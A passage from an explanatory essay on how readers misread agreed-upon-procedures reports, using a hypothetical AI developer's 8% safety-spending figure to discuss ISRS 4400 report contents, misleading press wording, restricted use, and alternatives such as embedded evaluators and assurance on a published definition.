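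A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show people Larkmoor's report with or without the list of tag changes, call it either an AUP report or an audit, and ask how confident they are in the 8%. Suppose the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.69 points, the gap between students and auditors under limited assurance, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, as they did in that experiment, the number of people in each of the two groups being compared would be:

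n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.9 / 0.69)² ≈ 119

To see whether expertise helps, the researchers would need similar numbers of AI specialists, who would be harder to recruit.

### Why the misreading happens

Readers mistake findings for assurance partly because of the accountant's name. The Block described Mazars as a "global auditor", although its South African affiliate had signed the report and was not acting as an auditor. The SEC statement reminds accountants not to let clients use their names to create a false sense of legitimacy. *Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?* (2019) reports an experiment in which investors perceived less risk as the accountant's involvement rose from none to a compilation, then a review, then an audit. In a compilation, an accountant helps present a company's accounts but gives no assurance on them.

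Readers are right to place some extra trust in a figure an accountant has checked, since the checks make it harder to invent. They go wrong when they extend that trust to questions the practitioner never looked at, such as whether the research was really about safety. Hiring an accountant voluntarily may also improve a company's image. The MBA students in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment rated management as somewhat more credible when it had chosen reasonable over limited assurance, though this result was only marginally significant. The auditors showed no such effect.

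Even professionals confuse auditing terms. Yeo & Yeo's *Using Agreed-Upon Procedures to Target Specific Items of Concern*, a page for potential clients on an accounting firm's website, wrongly says that an AUP engagement "provides limited assurance". CFA Institute's *Investors Want Audited Digital Financial Statements* (2017), from an association of investment professionals, refers to "AUP reviews". Calling an AUP engagement a "review" or an "audit" is reasonable in ordinary English, where "review" can mean any careful look and "audit" any outside check.

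Readers would be especially likely to mistake a report on AI safety spending for assurance, because Lifland and others already call for auditors to check compute disclosures. If Larkmoor published an AUP report, many readers would probably assume it was the audit they had been asking for. The experiment on greenhouse gas reports suggests that a label like "audit" could raise their confidence.

Precise numbers also lead readers to think that more was measured or tested than actually was. Binance's 101% covered one type of asset and depended on how Mazars treated loans, but it sounds like a measurement of whether Binance could pay its customers. Larkmoor's 7.95% has the same weakness, and readers may take the small correction as proof that someone tested the whole figure thoroughly. Reporting several percentages side by side would help careful readers, but Mazars printed both 97% and 101%,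 and news outlets still chose one of them for the headline. If Larkmoor's report contained 3.5%, 5.5% and 8.0%, its press office would presumably prefer to quote 8.0%.

The disclaimers tend to disappear as people retell the findings. Low and Boo's comparisons helped participants who had the report in front of them, but most people who hear about a developer's safety budget will never open the accountant's report. They might meet the finding in one of these forms:

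| Where the claim appears | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| AUP report | With the corrected computing costs, $477.0 million divided by $6,000.0 million is 7.95%. We express no opinion or assurance conclusion. |
| Larkmoor's press release | Independent accountants checked our safety spending and found one difference, worth $3 million. |
| News headline | Audit confirms Larkmoor spends 8% of R&D on safety |

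The press release is accurate but omits the classification rule and the fact that the accountants gave no opinion. A journalist could then write the headline in good faith, since people usually say "audit" when accountants check a company's spending. Mazars' statement about Binance reached the press only after the headlines had appeared. Larkmoor would be more likely to prevent the mistake if it named the classification rule in the same sentence as the percentage, because a journalist would then have to remove it deliberately.

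## Wording, publishing and citing the report

Larkmoor's practitioner writes the report and can set conditions on how Larkmoor quotes it, but can't write the headlines about it. Paragraph 30 of the IAASB's ISRS 4400 (Revised) lists 18 items that every AUP report must contain.

| Paragraph | Required content | What it tells Larkmoor's readers |
|---|---|---|
| 30(a)–(c) | A title that identifies an AUP report, the addressee and the subject | The subject is a schedule of safety spending |
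| 30(d) | The purpose, with a warning that the report may not suit another | Someone deciding whether to buy Larkmoor's shares is using it for another purpose |
| 30(e) | A description of AUP work, and the engaging party's acknowledgement that the procedures are appropriate | Larkmoor approved the checks on its own figure |
| 30(f) | The responsible party | Larkmoor answers for the $480 million |
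| 30(g), (k), (m) | Compliance with the standard, an ethics code and quality control rules | The firm accepts professional rules for the work |
| 30(h) | No representation that the procedures are appropriate | The accountant does not vouch for the choice of checks |
| 30(i) | No assurance, opinion or conclusion | The accountant does not vouch for the 8% either |
| 30(j) | Additional procedures might have revealed other matters | Rented chips could be missing from the log, for example |
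| 30(l) | The independence rules that applied, or a statement that none did | Whether the firm had to avoid financial ties to Larkmoor |
| 30(n), (o) | Each procedure and its findings, with details of exceptions | All the evidence about the spending |
| 30(p)–(r) | Signature, date and place | Who signed, and when the work was complete |

Eight of these items, (e) and (g) to (m), would read almost the same in a report on bitcoin or street paving, so regular readers probably skip them. Item (h) slightly understates the accountant's role. Accountants must refuse procedures they know to be inappropriate, so a reader may infer that the accountant saw nothing plainly wrong with the listed procedures, but not that the accountant endorsed them.

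A practitioner may add a summary of the findings, but under paragraph 32 it must be as objective and clear as the findings, and the report must state that reading the summary is no substitute for reading the full report. For Larkmoor, the summary "We performed ten procedures and found one exception" would be true but would omit the November change to the classification rule, which was not an exception. A fairer summary would give the $3.0 million difference and the rule change equal space.

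If the report mentions a machine-learning expert, paragraph 31 forbids any wording that makes the accountant seem less responsible for the findings. Under paragraph 34, the findings must also be clearly distinct from any other service, such as a recommendation that Larkmoor fix its rule before the year starts. The accountant could put that recommendation in its own document.

Two optional sentences would help the public more than most of the compulsory ones. In the first, the practitioner would state what the report does not cover. The IAASB suggests that practitioners may want to clarify this, for example by naming the financial statements as a whole, and Larkmoor's practitioner could add the safety of Larkmoor's models. In the second, the practitioner would describe a stronger service: "For an assurance report, we would also have assessed whether the classification rule was suitable and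 done enough testing to express a conclusion on the 8%."

The IAASB chose less explicit wording when it revised the standard. Its draft had the practitioner state that the work was not "a reasonable or limited assurance engagement", but the final text has only "not an assurance engagement", because readers might not understand the longer phrase. The IAASB also left a comparison of the two services out of the standard, partly to avoid confusing practitioners who do no assurance work. The shorter phrase is easier to read, but Low and Boo's experiment on assurance reports suggests that readers do better with an explicit comparison, and the standard does not prevent practitioners from adding one.

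AT-C 215 has counterparts to most of these statements. An American report has "independent" in its title, and the practitioner states that they did not conduct an examination or a review. The practitioner also includes the AICPA's warning that readers must judge the procedures for themselves. According to EY (2019), the AICPA added disclosures because users could misunderstand the reports. The American warning is more direct than anything in paragraph 30, and a practitioner under the international standard could usefully include it.

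### Restricted and general use

A general-use report is open to any reader, while a restricted one is meant only for the people it names. The old international standard restricted every report to the parties that had agreed to the procedures, because outsiders who didn't know the reasons for the procedures might misread the results.

The rule was awkward for funders and regulators who had not signed the engagement letter. According to the accounting firm Bonadio, US government agencies often dictated the procedures but were reluctant to take responsibility for them, which the old American standard required them to do. In a statement carried by Thomson Reuters, the AICPA's chief auditor, Bob Dohrer, said he saw a great need for auditors' expertise in "rapidly evolving subject matters" and thought general-use reports would make the service more valuable.

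These are good reasons for dropping the restriction, but they don't address the original worry about outsiders. Both standard-setters now rely on disclosures instead of the restriction. Mazars' report on Binance had most of the ISRS 4400 disclosures, and news outlets still called it an audit.

A practitioner may still restrict a report under either standard. The IAASB gives three factors to consider: a higher risk that other people will misunderstand the report, procedures designed only for internal users such as the board, and confidential information. Some jurisdictions allow limits on who may use a report but not on who may receive it, and others do the reverse. Accountants also have a financial motive to restrict reports. CAMICO, the liability insurer, warns that users who relied on a report could accuse the accountant of negligence for not making clear that the procedures did not meet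 their needs.

The risk of misunderstanding is high for a safety spending figure, so a cautious firm could justify restricting the report's use. The restriction would do little for the public if Larkmoor still announced the result, because outsiders would hear about the findings but could not read the procedures. Restricted use suits a first report to the board, but general use is better for a figure on a website, provided that the engagement letter requires Larkmoor to publish the whole report whenever it quotes any of it. The IAASB lets the parties add terms on use and distribution to that letter, and they could also agree that the firm sees each press release before it goes out.

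### A misleading press sentence and an accurate one

Suppose Larkmoor's press office drafts this:

> Independent auditors have verified that Larkmoor invested 8% of its R&D budget in making AI safe.

An accurate version is longer:

> Under our own classification rule, $477 million of our 2026 R&D spending, or 7.95%, counts as safety work; an accounting firm we hired carried out ten checks we had both agreed on and gave no opinion on the figure.

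Calling the firm "independent" is wrong because the contract did not require independence, so the report states that no independence rules applied. The word would be correct under AT-C 215, but many readers would take it to mean that Larkmoor had no say in the checks. "An accounting firm we hired" avoids both problems.

The firm may well audit other companies, but it was not acting as Larkmoor's auditor here. "Verified" suggests that the firm reached a conclusion about the whole figure. "Carried out ten checks" describes what it did, and "that we had agreed with it" shows that Larkmoor helped to choose the checks.

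"Invested" suggests that Larkmoor paid out the whole amount for safety. Two thirds of it comes from allocations of shared costs, so "counts as" is more accurate. "In making AI safe" is the worst part of the draft because it presents a label on an approval form as the purpose of the spending, and perhaps even as its result. The accurate version puts the classification rule first, where an editor short of space is less likely to cut it.

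Rounding 7.95% to 8% is fair, but the exact amounts are still useful because readers can find them in the accountant's report.

Even the accurate sentence omits the November change, which added $20 million. Without that change, the corrected share would be 7.6%. Larkmoor should disclose this and the $3 million correction in the next sentence. The press office could leave both out without breaching the standard, because paragraph 32 applies only to a summary inside the report.

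### Questions for a reader

A journalist, investor or official reading Larkmoor's report could start with the questions below. A finished report doesn't label its contents with the letters used in paragraph 30, but the headings in the IAASB's example reports make the answers fairly easy to find.

| Question | Where to look | Larkmoor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an opinion on the figure? | Title and practitioner's responsibilities: 30(a), 30(i) | No |
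| What was the report for? | Purpose: 30(d) | To help readers see whether the records support the claim and whether Larkmoor followed its own rule |
| Who accepted the checks as appropriate? | Responsibilities of the parties: 30(e) | Larkmoor alone |
| Did the accountant have to be independent? | Ethics statement: 30(l) | No |
| What counts as safety, and did the rule change? | Procedure 2 and its finding: 30(n), 30(o) | The post-training share rose from 15% to 20% in November |
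| What did the accountant compare the figure with? | Each procedure: 30(n) | Mainly the ledger, payroll, computing log and approval forms |
| How big an error could go unreported? | Thresholds in the procedures: A41 | Up to $0.5 million in most totals |
| Did anyone change the checks after work began? | Any note on dates or changes: A56, A57 | No note, which proves little because such notes are optional |

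A journalist who is short of time should read the first and fifth answers. An investor whose contract defines safety spending should compare that definition with Larkmoor's rule before looking at the amounts, because a clean finding under a different rule is of little use. An official with the power to demand documents can answer the last question by requesting the engagement letter and all its amendments, which paragraph 35 requires the practitioner to keep.

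### What else a developer could commission

Larkmoor could involve outsiders in choosing the procedures, admit expert evaluators, or publish a definition and seek assurance.

| Option | What it adds | What it costs | What the developer still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures agreed with outside users | Checks that the developer might not have proposed | Time to negotiate, and some disclosure about its records | Which outsiders to ask, and usually the classification rule |
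| Embedded evaluators | Expert judgement about the safety work itself | Staff time, specialist evaluators and deep access | Which evaluators to admit and, at Anthropic, some of what they must redact |
| Assurance on a published definition | A conclusion about the whole figure | Much more testing, and a definition that can support it | The definition, unless an outside body writes it |

**Procedures agreed with outside users.** Larkmoor could send draft procedures to a few safety researchers and an investor, and ask them to propose changes before anyone exports the log. One of them might well ask for the extra check of comparing the log with supplier contracts, which could reveal rented chips missing from the denominator. If the researchers and the investor then acknowledged that the procedures were appropriate, the practitioner would record this in the report.

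This is probably the cheapest improvement, but outside researchers may be reluctant to take part, because approving the procedures would attach their names to a report on records they have never seen. Larkmoor could make this easier by asking them only to comment on the draft, then publishing their comments with its reasons for any it rejected. It could still pick friendly researchers, so readers would need to know their names.

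**Embedded evaluators.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would help assess both finished models and how Anthropic trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Anthropic, they would also monitor metrics such as its 6% estimate.

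The first evaluators, staff from METR, started work within weeks, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October. There are six of them, and they have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator in that position could read the code of a project labelled "detecting deception", question the engineers and write that the project looked like product work, a judgement that an accountant performing agreed-upon procedures could not include in a report.

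Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. Anthropic names compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to share in full, so a detailed breakdown of safety compute might be among the first things redacted. METR dealt with redactions in its November assessment by printing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust its judgement on ambiguous evidence they could not see.

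The cost is hard to estimate for a single company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That averages at least $400 million a year between them, but it pays for testing models and safeguards. Checking a safety budget would be a tiny part of that work, so ten agreed-upon procedures would surely cost far less.

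Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Reporting standards for AUP engagements are much more developed. Evaluators could follow the accountants' practice of printing each procedure beside its result, at least where their work consists of counting.

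The independence of evaluators is less settled. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But developers currently choose which evaluators to admit, which gives evaluators some reason to stay on good terms with them. Legislation could limit that choice. In November, Dario Amodei (2026) outlined an early proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a frontier AI law that would cover embedded evaluators, with testing and auditing as a separate element. Such a law would still let each developer decide what "safety spending" means unless it defined the term.

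**Assurance on a published definition.** An assurance practitioner chooses the tests, so Larkmoor could not keep a weakness out of the report by leaving a check off the list. The practitioner would also have to look for compute missing from the log. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not using external compute or misclassifying capabilities work to get round the disclosure. Only an assurance practitioner could express a conclusion on whether that statement was true.

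Assurance would cost more, and the total would depend on how often Larkmoor reported. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, or 26 a year. Full assurance on each would be a heavy burden, so an annual assurance report with a few agreed-upon procedures in between might be more practical. Larkmoor would also have to rewrite its rule first, because a practitioner assessing the current one for neutrality would surely ask why the post-training share for the whole year rose in November.

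A published definition can still be a poor one. If Larkmoor wrote a generous definition and a practitioner accepted it as suitable, Larkmoor could receive a clean opinion on the 13.3% figure. In Vera-Muñoz and colleagues' experiment, a positive conclusion raised readers' confidence, so a clean opinion on a generous definition might mislead the public more than a list of findings would. Assurance would be most useful if someone other than the developer wrote the definition, such as a regulator or researchers with no stake in the result.
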